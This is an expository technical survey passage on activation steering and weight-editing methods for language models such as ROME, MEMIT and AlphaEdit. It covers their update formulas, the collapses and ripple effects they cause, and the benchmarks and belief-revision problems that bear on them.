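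For example, let h be (0, 0.8, 0.6), and suppose the developer wants the first entry to be 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If changes to the second entry do nine times as much damage as equal changes to the others, the total damage is 0.6² + 9 × 0.16² + 0.12², or about 0.60. COAST would keep more of the second entry and less of the third, giving about (0.6, 0.73, 0.33) and a damage of 0.48 for the same strength along the steering direction.

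Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models and measured their accuracy on six short benchmarks. At the same level of steering success, COAST gave up to 20% better accuracy than simply adding a vector. Its average accuracy was within half a percentage point of Slerp's in every model, and slightly lower in two of the four. Most of the benefit over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does. COAST slows the model by only 0.9–4%.

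The damage formula could also be useful for forecasting. In Qwen2.5-14B, average damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of the six benchmarks. But the comparison covered only two steering methods at various strengths, and stronger steering tends to both raise damage and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula can be used to distinguish a harmful vector from a harmless one at equal strength. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they would not detect a change like the loss of initiative that Ong and colleagues measured.

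## Editing one fact in the weights, and the damage it can do

Steering affects every answer while it is switched on, so it is a clumsy way to correct a single fact. To make an old model name Inter Miami as Messi's club, a developer can instead change a matrix inside one of its MLPs. The best-known editing methods calculate the new matrix with a formula, which can also be used to predict some of the edit's side effects.

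### A matrix as a store of facts

Editing methods treat W, the second of an MLP's two matrices, as a key-value store. W multiplies a key vector, k, to produce a value, Wk, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.) At the last token of "Lionel Messi", the key identifies Messi and the value holds information about him, such as his club.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter most in recalling a fact by damaging a model's input and then repairing one part of the computation at a time. They used 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completes correctly. Adding noise to the vectors for the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8%. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token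 of the name, around layer 15, raised it to 15%. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more than attention did.

This method locates a fact only roughly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting edits, tested it on three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The method pointed to a different layer for each wording (16, 12 and 20).

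Editing a fact is complicated because W gives a value for every possible key, rather than storing each fact in a separate slot. A change that gives Messi's key a new value will also change the values of most other keys.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (short for rank-one model editing), has three steps.

1. Find Messi's key, k\*. ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of his name and averages the resulting keys.
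2. Find a new value, v\*. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami" when it replaces the MLP's output at his name. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Lionel Messi is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

Many changes to W would satisfy the third step. ROME picks the one that disturbs the stored keys least. Let Δ be the change to W, and let r = v\* − Wk\* be the difference between Messi's new value and his old one. The edit requires Δk\* = r. The disturbance is the squared length of Δk, added up over all stored keys. This sum equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, where

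C = Σ k kᵀ

is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which records how strongly they use each direction. (The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Minimising the disturbance under the condition Δk\* = r, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition, gives

ΔC = λ k\*ᵀ, and so Δ = λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* gives r = λ (k\* · C⁻¹k\*). Solving this for λ gives the update:

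Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by minimising the total error on the stored keys, assuming that W already fits them as well as possible. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so they estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### Forecasting which subjects will change

To see what the edit does to another subject with key k, multiply Δ by k:

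Δk = r × (k · C⁻¹k\*) / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

Every other key's value therefore moves along the same line as Messi's. How far it moves is the distance Messi's value moves multiplied by the overlap between the two keys.

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two entries per key. Messi's key is (2, 1) and Neymar's is (2, −1). The developer estimates C as the average of k kᵀ over these two keys, which is a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Using the sum instead would make no difference, because the scale cancels out. This gives C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1) and k\* · C⁻¹k\* = 2. In the values, the first entry stands for Paris and the second for Miami.

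| Player | Key | Overlap | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messi | (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Neymar | (2, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mbappé | (2, 0.5) | 0.75 | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Marquinhos | (2, −2) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The edit changes Messi's value to Miami and leaves Neymar's at Paris. Without C, the overlap would be the ordinary product of the keys, and Neymar's value would move 60% of the way to Miami. But the developer left Mbappé out of the sample, and his value moves 75% of the way. Marquinhos's value moves slightly away from Miami, which strengthens his association with Paris.

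A developer can calculate these overlaps for any list of subjects before making the edit. The overlaps don't depend on the new club, so the same players are at risk whether the edit changes Messi's club to Miami or Madrid. The forecast is exact at the edited layer because the edit doesn't change the earlier layers, so a given text produces the same keys as before.

The formula predicts only the shifted value, which later layers then process, so a shift of 0.75 might or might not change the club the model names for Mbappé. The formula also doesn't help much in predicting whether the model keeps its other facts about Messi. Questions about his date of birth or his national team use nearly the same key, with an overlap close to 1, so the model keeps those facts only if v\* still contains them.

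### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts they wrote for this purpose. False facts make a good test because the model can't have learned them before the edit. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, the old object should remain more probable.

In GPT-2 XL, nearly 100% of ROME's edits succeeded, and they also worked on 96% of reworded prompts. The score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 78% to 75%, whereas ordinary training of one layer on the new fact cut it to 40%. Fifteen volunteers who read samples of generated text found ROME's slightly less fluent than text produced after a more restrained kind of training, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores.

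It is hard to predict whether a particular edit will succeed. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tried to do so from how improbable the new fact was under the model before the edit. More improbable facts were harder to insert, but for ROME the correlation was only 0.29 in GPT-2 Large and 0.06 in the larger GPT-J.

A successful edit may also work differently from a fact learned in training. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, "Germany" was the leading candidate from layer 24 onward, whereas "South" had become the leading candidate only at layer 42 in the unedited model.

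### One edit that wrecks a model

In 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit can ruin a model. They applied the CounterFact edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model, and measured the copy's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 50, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse and found 77 cases in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. The worst edit to Llama 2 raised its perplexity from 37 to 7,751 and cut its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 78% to 51%, where guessing gets 50%.

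These collapses are rare, at most about four in a thousand edits, which helps explain why they hadn't shown up in average scores. The usual test for side effects, which checks unrelated facts, could miss them too. GPT-2 XL passed this test after an edit about an Apple product, even though its perplexity was 6,275. It failed the test after an edit about Vanderbilt University, but its perplexity was normal.

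*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, explained most of the collapses. ROME's code used two different versions of the subject's key in the formula, one averaged over different texts placed before the name and one for the name alone. The two are usually similar. But the first token of a prompt has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key differs considerably from other tokens' keys. If the whole subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the two versions hardly overlap and the formula's denominator is close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 9.6 in normal ones.

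In the Messi example, the denominator was 2. If the code had paired C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1) with a second version of Messi's key, (−1.9, 1), the denominator would have been 0.05 and the whole update would have been 40 times too large. Mbappé's value would have moved by 30r instead of 0.75r.

Benz and colleagues tested this explanation on three new edits to GPT-2 XL. Two were harmless. One of these placed Sri Lanka to the south of Australia and had a subject of several tokens. The other made Paris the capital of Germany and had a one-token subject in the middle of the prompt. The third edit, which placed China in Antarctica, had "China" as the first and only token of the subject. It raised perplexity 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the weight change, both normally around 10, were off by a factor of about a thousand.

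Three edits are a small test, but the result fits the earlier cases. It also means a developer can foresee this kind of collapse, because calculating the denominator requires only the keys and C. The 21 collapses in Llama 2 remain unexplained. Their subjects mostly ended in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr."

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently found the same flaw and offered corrected code. Using one version of the key throughout prevents the collapse but doesn't by itself make the edit work. In Yang and colleagues' test on the GPT-2 XL collapse cases, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, close to normal, but only 5% of the edits succeeded. The corrected edit stores the fact under the averaged key, but a prompt that starts with the subject produces a different key. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of those prompts, all the edits succeeded.

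### Many facts at once

A developer who wants to update every footballer after a transfer window has thousands of facts to change. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one update for all of them:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is the key for a new fact, and the matching column of R is the change to be made to that fact's value. C₀ is the average of k kᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a factor, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old values count against the new ones.

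ROME requires W to fit the new fact exactly, while MEMIT fits it only approximately, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator. If C₀ is the matrix from the example, the denominator becomes 3, so Messi's value moves only two thirds of the way and Mbappé's moves half. Both shifts shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of intended to unintended change is no better than ROME's here. But MEMIT's denominator can't fall below 1 as long as the keys are consistent, which protects it from ROME's kind of collapse.

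MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. This makes side effects harder to forecast, because the change to layer 3 alters the keys that reach layer 4, and MEMIT has to recalculate the keys after each layer. A developer would have to do the same on a copy of the model to get the overlaps.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The model then gave the right answer for 97% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the model got 21% of the new facts right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

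### Editing in unused directions

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) go further and try to leave the values of the stored keys completely unchanged. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions orthogonal to all of them. A projection matrix P restricts the update Δ to these directions. Since Pk = 0 for every sampled key k, (W + ΔP)k = Wk for any Δ.

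Suppose each player's key has a third entry, which is 0 for everyone in the sample and 1 for Messi. AlphaEdit would change only the weights in W that multiply this third entry. Neymar and any other player with a 0 there would keep exactly the same values. If a player outside the sample had 0.9 there, that player's value would change by 90% as much as Messi's. If Messi's third entry were 0, AlphaEdit couldn't change his value.

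Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys.

| Method | New facts | Stored keys |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Get exactly the chosen value at the edited layer | Move as little as possible in total |
| MEMIT | Move towards the chosen values | Count against the new facts in a compromise |
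| AlphaEdit | Move towards the chosen values, as far as unused directions allow | Keep their values almost exactly, if they were in the sample |

None of the three guarantees anything about subjects that the sample represents badly, or about what later layers do with the result.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods after making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. They applied the edits to the same model in succession, in batches of 100 for the methods that allow batching.

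| | New facts | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

Each test compares two possible answers, so a ruined model would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT score not far above that. AlphaEdit does much better, but its score for neighbouring subjects still fell by 21 percentage points. AlphaEdit caused no loss on another benchmark, ZsRE, which asks about unrelated facts. Its protection therefore seems to work for distant subjects but partly fail for similar ones, whose keys are more likely to share the directions the edit uses.

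### Realistic questions

These success rates also depend on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model got wrong from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the answers one at a time. Under the usual tests, the methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama 2 7B had to answer the questions normally, the methods' average success rate was 38.5%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

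One reason is that the usual test feeds the model the correct answer as it goes. Suppose the answer is "Inter Miami" and the model starts with "Paris". The test replaces "Paris" with "Inter" before the model continues, and if the model then produces "Miami", the answer counts as half right. In real use, the model would have to continue from its own mistake.

The usual test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model would generate next. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. A language model acting as judge accepted 95% of the answers from Llama 3 8B edited with ROME when they were cut to the correct length, but only 48% when the edited model stopped on its own. Adding task instructions to the prompt raised the 48% to 56%.

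Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 corrections to the same model, one after another. Success averaged about 9% across the methods and three models, and neither ROME nor MEMIT got above 0.2%. Both also destroyed nearly all the models' correct answers to unrelated questions. A method called GRACE, which stores new facts in an added module, preserved those answers perfectly but corrected only about 2% of the errors. Simply training one layer on each new fact did best, at 41%, but it also badly damaged unrelated answers.

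MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% on Llama 3 8B with any batch size tested. This is partly because later edits overwrite earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues applied 100 edits in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the later ones.

### Thousands of edits

AlphaEdit was not among the methods in that test. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its original success rates and then continued to 10,000 edits. The edited models kept their general ability through about 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported. Llama 3 8B then declined, mostly after 5,000 edits. By 10,000, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on a set of yes-or-no questions had fallen from over 0.8 to under 0.1, which is worse than guessing,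 so it had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

The results for the edited facts are harder to interpret. In all four models tested, the success rate was at least 97% after 2,000 edits and 48–49% after 5,000. But in GPT-J it was back to 98% after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether the model recovered or the measurement went wrong. Such a full recovery makes the figures for 5,000 edits look doubtful. The decline in Llama 3's general ability is better established because the two researchers measured it after every 1,000 edits.

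They suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of unused directions. If so, a developer could estimate in advance how many edits a model can take. They didn't test this, and they note that the limit may depend on the order and batch size of the edits.

Even 2,000 edits may do more harm than the scores show. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, although their probabilities for the new facts matched the original results. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the editing.

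AlphaEdit also failed on two other models. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, its success rate was only 45% in Gemma 2 2B and 49% in Phi-3 3.8B, compared with 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which may break the method's assumption that the effect of a change to W reaches the hidden state unaltered. A developer could have noticed this difference by checking the model's design before editing, but not from the benchmark results for Llama and GPT models.

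### Does a small change have a small footprint?

The argument for precision assumes that fine control allows a small change. Most ROME edits fit this assumption. When Yang and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly chosen normal edits on separate copies of GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity was 74, compared with 69 before editing. But the edit about China showed that targeting a single fact doesn't guarantee a small change to the weights.

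The second premise, that a small change has a small footprint, is only partly right, because the footprint depends on the change's direction as well as its size. The collapsed models did have much larger weight changes than the stable ones. But in the two-entry example, the changes r(1, 0) and r(0, 1) are equally large, and the first moves Messi's and Neymar's values by twice r, while the second moves them by r or −r. With AlphaEdit, a change in a truly unused direction leaves the sampled keys' values the same, however large it is. The overlap between keys is therefore a better guide to an edit's footprint than the size of the change.

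A developer can avoid sudden collapses by checking the denominator in each edit's update formula. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model's recall of neighbouring facts also gets steadily worse as ROME or MEMIT edits one fact after another.

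## Whether an edited fact changes the facts that follow from it

The usual tests of an edit cover the new fact, rewordings of it and facts about other subjects, but not the facts that follow from the new one. A model could therefore pass all of them and still place Messi in the French league.

### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to find such gaps, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. In their main example, an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then test the edit's effects with six kinds of question.

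| Test | Question about | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | Prince is now one of them |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Carminowe's profession is now one of them |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
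| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | The same as before |

The first four tests are for ripple effects and the last two for side effects.

Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, then generated 19 to 27 questions per edit. The edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Every question is at most two steps from the edited fact in the database, so the test would not detect an edit to the capital of France that also changed the model's answer about the population of Poland.

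### The first results

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND on four open models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%.

Even these averages overstate how well editing works, because they include easy tests. Scores for subject aliasing never fell below 86%, while logical generalisation was much harder and depended on the subject. ROME on GPT-J scored 54% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more related facts, so an edit requires more changes.

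Cohen and colleagues did better with a simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points.

They also sorted 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and editing method. After ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of these cases, avoided the question with a word like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. In every combination, at least 68% of the wrong answers differed from the old ones. So when an edit fails to update a related fact, a developer can't assume the model will still give the old answer.

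### Newer methods on the same questions

Some successes on RippleEdits are weak evidence that a model can infer what follows from an edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that the edit itself contained the answer to 32% of the questions. After the edit about Prince, for example, a model that answers "Carminowe" to every question about siblings will often be right.

Liu and colleagues therefore scored these questions separately, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Ordinary training on the new fact raised the score from 12% to 76% on ripple questions whose answer appeared in the edit. On questions whose answer did not appear there, the score fell from 9% to 8%, and MEMIT reached only 13%. Their own method, PropMEND, trains a second network to adjust the gradient so that the edited model can answer follow-up questions. It scored 22% when the answer was not in the edit,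 the same as putting the fact in the prompt.

PropMEND's success also depends on what the second network was trained on. In a more controlled test with invented people and well-known places, the edited model answered 64% of follow-up questions correctly when the entities and relations had appeared in that training, but only 18% when neither had.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, August 2026) suggests that the prompt still has the advantage. Singh ran 100 RippleEdits edits, with the same subjects for every method. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory. Singh's own method, INLAY, leaves the model unchanged and raises the logits of a stored answer when a question seems to match it.

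| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 40% | 44% |
| WISE | 34% | 14% |
| INLAY | 23% | 29% |
| AlphaEdit | 14% | 17% |
| ROME | 13% | 15% |
| No edit | 7% | 15% |

The unedited models scored above zero, presumably because some questions are about facts that should stay the same. On Qwen, ROME scored no higher than the unedited model.

These scores are much lower than those from 2023, but the two sets aren't comparable if they cover different edits and questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, follows the original procedure and scores only the edits that took hold, which left between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits, depending on the model and method. A method that fails on the hard edits can then get a good average on the easy ones.

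Other benchmarks can't measure whether a model applies its edits too widely, because they don't penalize it for doing so. Singh tried every available response to 1,689 questions from three datasets and found no question for which ignoring the edit was the only right choice.

*ChainEdit* instead handles ripple effects by working out the consequences of an edit and editing those too. It collects rules from Wikidata, such as that a person's mother is their father's spouse, and keeps those that the language model also labels as generally true. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the method queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, it adds a second edit making Mary the mother of Alice.

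The extra edits raised logical generalisation from 19% to 59% with MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, but the share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90%. MEMIT works poorly when several new facts are about one subject, and a modified version brought the share back to 98%.

*ChainEdit* also identifies a flaw in RippleEdits. Some low scores reflect gaps in the model's knowledge that were there before the edit. Suppose an edit changes which university someone attended, and the model is then asked which city they studied in. If it already had the wrong city for that university, it may reason correctly from the edit and still fail.

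### Forecasting where an edit will spread

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using gradients to predict, before an edit, which other facts will change.

Let g_x be the gradient of the probability that the model gives its current answer about fact x, and g_y the same for fact y. If training adds ηg_x to the weights, where η is small, the probability for y changes by about η(g_x · g_y). It rises if the two gradients point in similar directions and hardly changes if they are perpendicular. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which a developer can calculate from the unedited model. But ROME and MEMIT don't just step along a gradient, so it takes an experiment to find out whether GradSim predicts how their edits affect other facts.

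On GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, GradSim correlated at up to 0.85 with how well an edit spread to facts that should change. The results fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between the clusters. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability.

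One of their edits, which makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, illustrates what can go wrong:

- The edited model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. The gradients for the statement and its negation are very similar, so the edit raises the probability of "Syria" in both.
- When the question is which language he speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for "Syria" as an answer to this question is closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" is.
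- Edits in one language often fail to carry over to another. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, GradSim between the two versions of a fact was mostly near zero.

A high GradSim therefore means that an answer is likely to change when the fact is edited, whether or not it should. "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" are nearly the same text, and the method cannot detect that they need opposite treatment.

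Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict the side effects of editing one fact on another with a method called CLaRE. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each fact's subject, in one middle layer, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two states. CLaRE needs no gradients and runs 2.7 times as fast as GradSim. They tested it with five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact for each model.

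CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the change in the other fact was 0.70–0.92, compared with 0.31–0.69 for GradSim. Baser and colleagues ignored the direction of the change, which may be why GradSim does better here than in Qin and colleagues' test of facts that should stay the same. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations. Their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives CLaRE a correlation of only 0.62–0.71 for Llama 3, well below the 0.80–0.88 in their main results.

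The ranking can still help a developer decide what to test. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection, far more than anyone would list by hand. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, had already reported that edits tend to disturb facts with similar representations, even when the facts have no obvious connection. Their remedy is to find the facts that changed most and retrain the model on them, but this can only be done after the edit.

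Like GradSim, CLaRE can't distinguish ripple effects from side effects. The model's hidden state at "Lionel Messi" is the same in every question that begins with his name, so CLaRE gives his league and his date of birth the same score, although only one of them should change.

### Neighbours that need different changes

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, edits spread to 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to unused directions, spoiled the most, at 71.2%.

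A short calculation shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose the keys for Messi's club and his national team, k₁ and k₂, are 0.1 apart, and the edit has to move the value for the club by a distance of 2 without changing the value for the national team. If Δ is the change to the matrix, then Δk₁ has length 2 and Δk₂ is zero, so Δ(k₁ − k₂) also has length 2. The change must therefore stretch the difference between the keys 20-fold. It also stretches any other key's component in that direction by the same factor.

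The measurements fit this explanation. Among facts that should change, edits spread best to those whose keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. When the keys were very close, edits could spread less well if the facts needed different new values. Among facts that should stay the same, those with closer keys were damaged more. These are correlations, because it is hard to move two keys apart and measure the effect.

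The paper's own method, JNO, first lists the related facts that should change and those that should stay. It then plans all the new values together, with penalties for giving close keys very different values and for large changes near facts that should stay. Before changing the weights, it checks whether the planned values would produce the right answers. It rejects the edit if the main fact fails this check, or if more than one related fact does.

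On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72% for logical generalisation, compared with 63% for the next best of nine other methods. All of them edited the related facts directly, which helps explain why even ROME reached 54%. On the preservation test, JNO scored 64% and the next best method scored 50%.

JNO rejected only 3.7% of the edits, but when it applied those too, its two scores fell to 66% and 57%. Rejected edits count in the scores, so JNO didn't raise them by leaving out hard cases. The edits accumulated in one model, and a few bad ones may have damaged many others. The check is therefore a useful forecast, and it takes little extra computation because the method has to plan the values anyway.

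### Damage at a distance

Rinberg and colleagues set out to measure the side effects of unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. They started from 584 topics in a test of dangerous biology, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions.

All eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became less related to the target. With TAR and GradDiff, it stayed well below normal even on distant topics. Earlier evaluations of the same models had reported little loss on a general knowledge test.

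The intended change was also narrower than it seemed. The models did much worse on the original test questions than on new questions about the same or closely related topics. A developer who checked only the original test might believe that a model had lost its knowledge of a subject when it had mainly lost the ability to answer those questions.

The damage curves look alike across models, so they could be used to forecast damage, but the evidence for this similarity is weaker than the number of models suggests. Rinberg and colleagues tested one method, ELM, on all four model families and a second, RMU, on only two. The curves are also averages, so they don't show which facts about allergies a model will lose.

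### Which facts should change?

So far, the right answers have come from Wikidata and hand-written rules. But it isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. If an edit moves Rome to France, for example, the right answers about the Colosseum's location and the Romans' language depend on how Rome came to be there. If France annexed it last year, the Colosseum is in France but the Romans still speak Italian. If the border has been there for 500 years, they probably speak French. If the ancient Romans founded their city on the Rhône, the Colosseum might be there too, or someone else might have built it in Italy.

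In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) connect this problem to belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The classic theory is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It requires the agent to stay consistent and to follow a principle of minimal change, giving up beliefs with as little explanatory power and informational value as possible.

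Take three beliefs about the Colosseum:

1. The Colosseum is in Rome.
2. The Colosseum is in Italy.
3. Whatever is in a city is in that city's country.

Suppose an agent believes that the Colosseum is in Rome, that the Colosseum is in Italy, and that anything in a city is in that city's country. The new belief that Rome is in France, and not in Italy, is consistent with any two of these but not with all three. The principle of changing as few beliefs as possible favors keeping the third, a general rule that supports many others, but it doesn't clearly decide between the first two. The agent could conclude that the Colosseum is in France, or that it is in Italy but not in Rome. Arguably, the agent should give up the belief that the Colosseum is in Italy, because it held that belief only because it thought Rome was in Italy. But this requires a record of why the agent believes each thing, and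 a language model has no obvious record of this kind.

Hase and colleagues note that philosophers have no generally accepted theory of which other beliefs to give up when one changes. David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one in which the new belief is true, but it is often unclear which world that is. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, for example, both might be American or both Canadian. Other edits have consequences that nobody can list. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and called it rock.

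Many consequences of an edited fact are also a matter of degree. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. And a person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, but an edit usually has no source or context to help interpret it.

The benchmarks have the same problem on a small scale. In the example about Prince, his mother should stay the same. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would give Prince Nicholas Carminowe's mother. *ChainEdit* discusses a similar case with fathers. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father may have adopted the other, but both can't have happened. It records both possibilities and lets the user choose.

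### Replies to the problem

One reply is that most of these puzzles come from false edits, such as moving Rome, which developers rarely need to make. Researchers use false edits because a model won't have already learned them. When a fact really changes, such as which club Messi plays for, what actually happened determines what else is true. Hase and colleagues suggest testing edits on events that happened after a model's training data ends, but they doubt that such events are representative of the old mistakes that developers also want to correct.

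Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that language models are unsuitable as editable stores of knowledge, and recommended alternatives such as keeping up-to-date documents for the model to consult. Singh's results support this for ripple effects, since putting the fact in the prompt worked better than every weight edit. Hase and colleagues discuss this critique but think that developers still need control over what a model believes, and a document can conflict with what is in the weights.

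One could also deny that a language model has beliefs in the relevant sense. If it is more like a database, whoever maintains it is responsible for its inconsistencies. If it imitates many authors, an edit may change what it says when imitating one of them but not the others. Hase and colleagues leave the question open because training a model to answer truthfully gives it something like a single view of the world, but nobody knows to what extent.

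### A perfectly local edit

To avoid these ambiguities, Hase and colleagues invented a world in which the right answer can be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and places and trained a small model with 83 million weights on them. Some facts in this world depend on others. For example, a person's school affects their likely occupation.

A Bayesian model of the same sentences gives the exact probability of each occupation after an edit:

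P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose an edit makes it 95% certain that a woman went to San Salvador University, where 70% of graduates become politicians, and that the figure for her old school is 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

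Hase and colleagues edited their model by training a small addition to its MLP matrices, a method that does about as well as ROME. They looked at edits that should also change the most likely answer to a second question about the same person, for example from film producer to politician. The edited model got the edited fact right in 100% of cases, but gave the right new answer to the second question in only 1%. Its accuracy on facts about other subjects fell from 91% to 90% for the same relation and stayed at 98% for the other relation.

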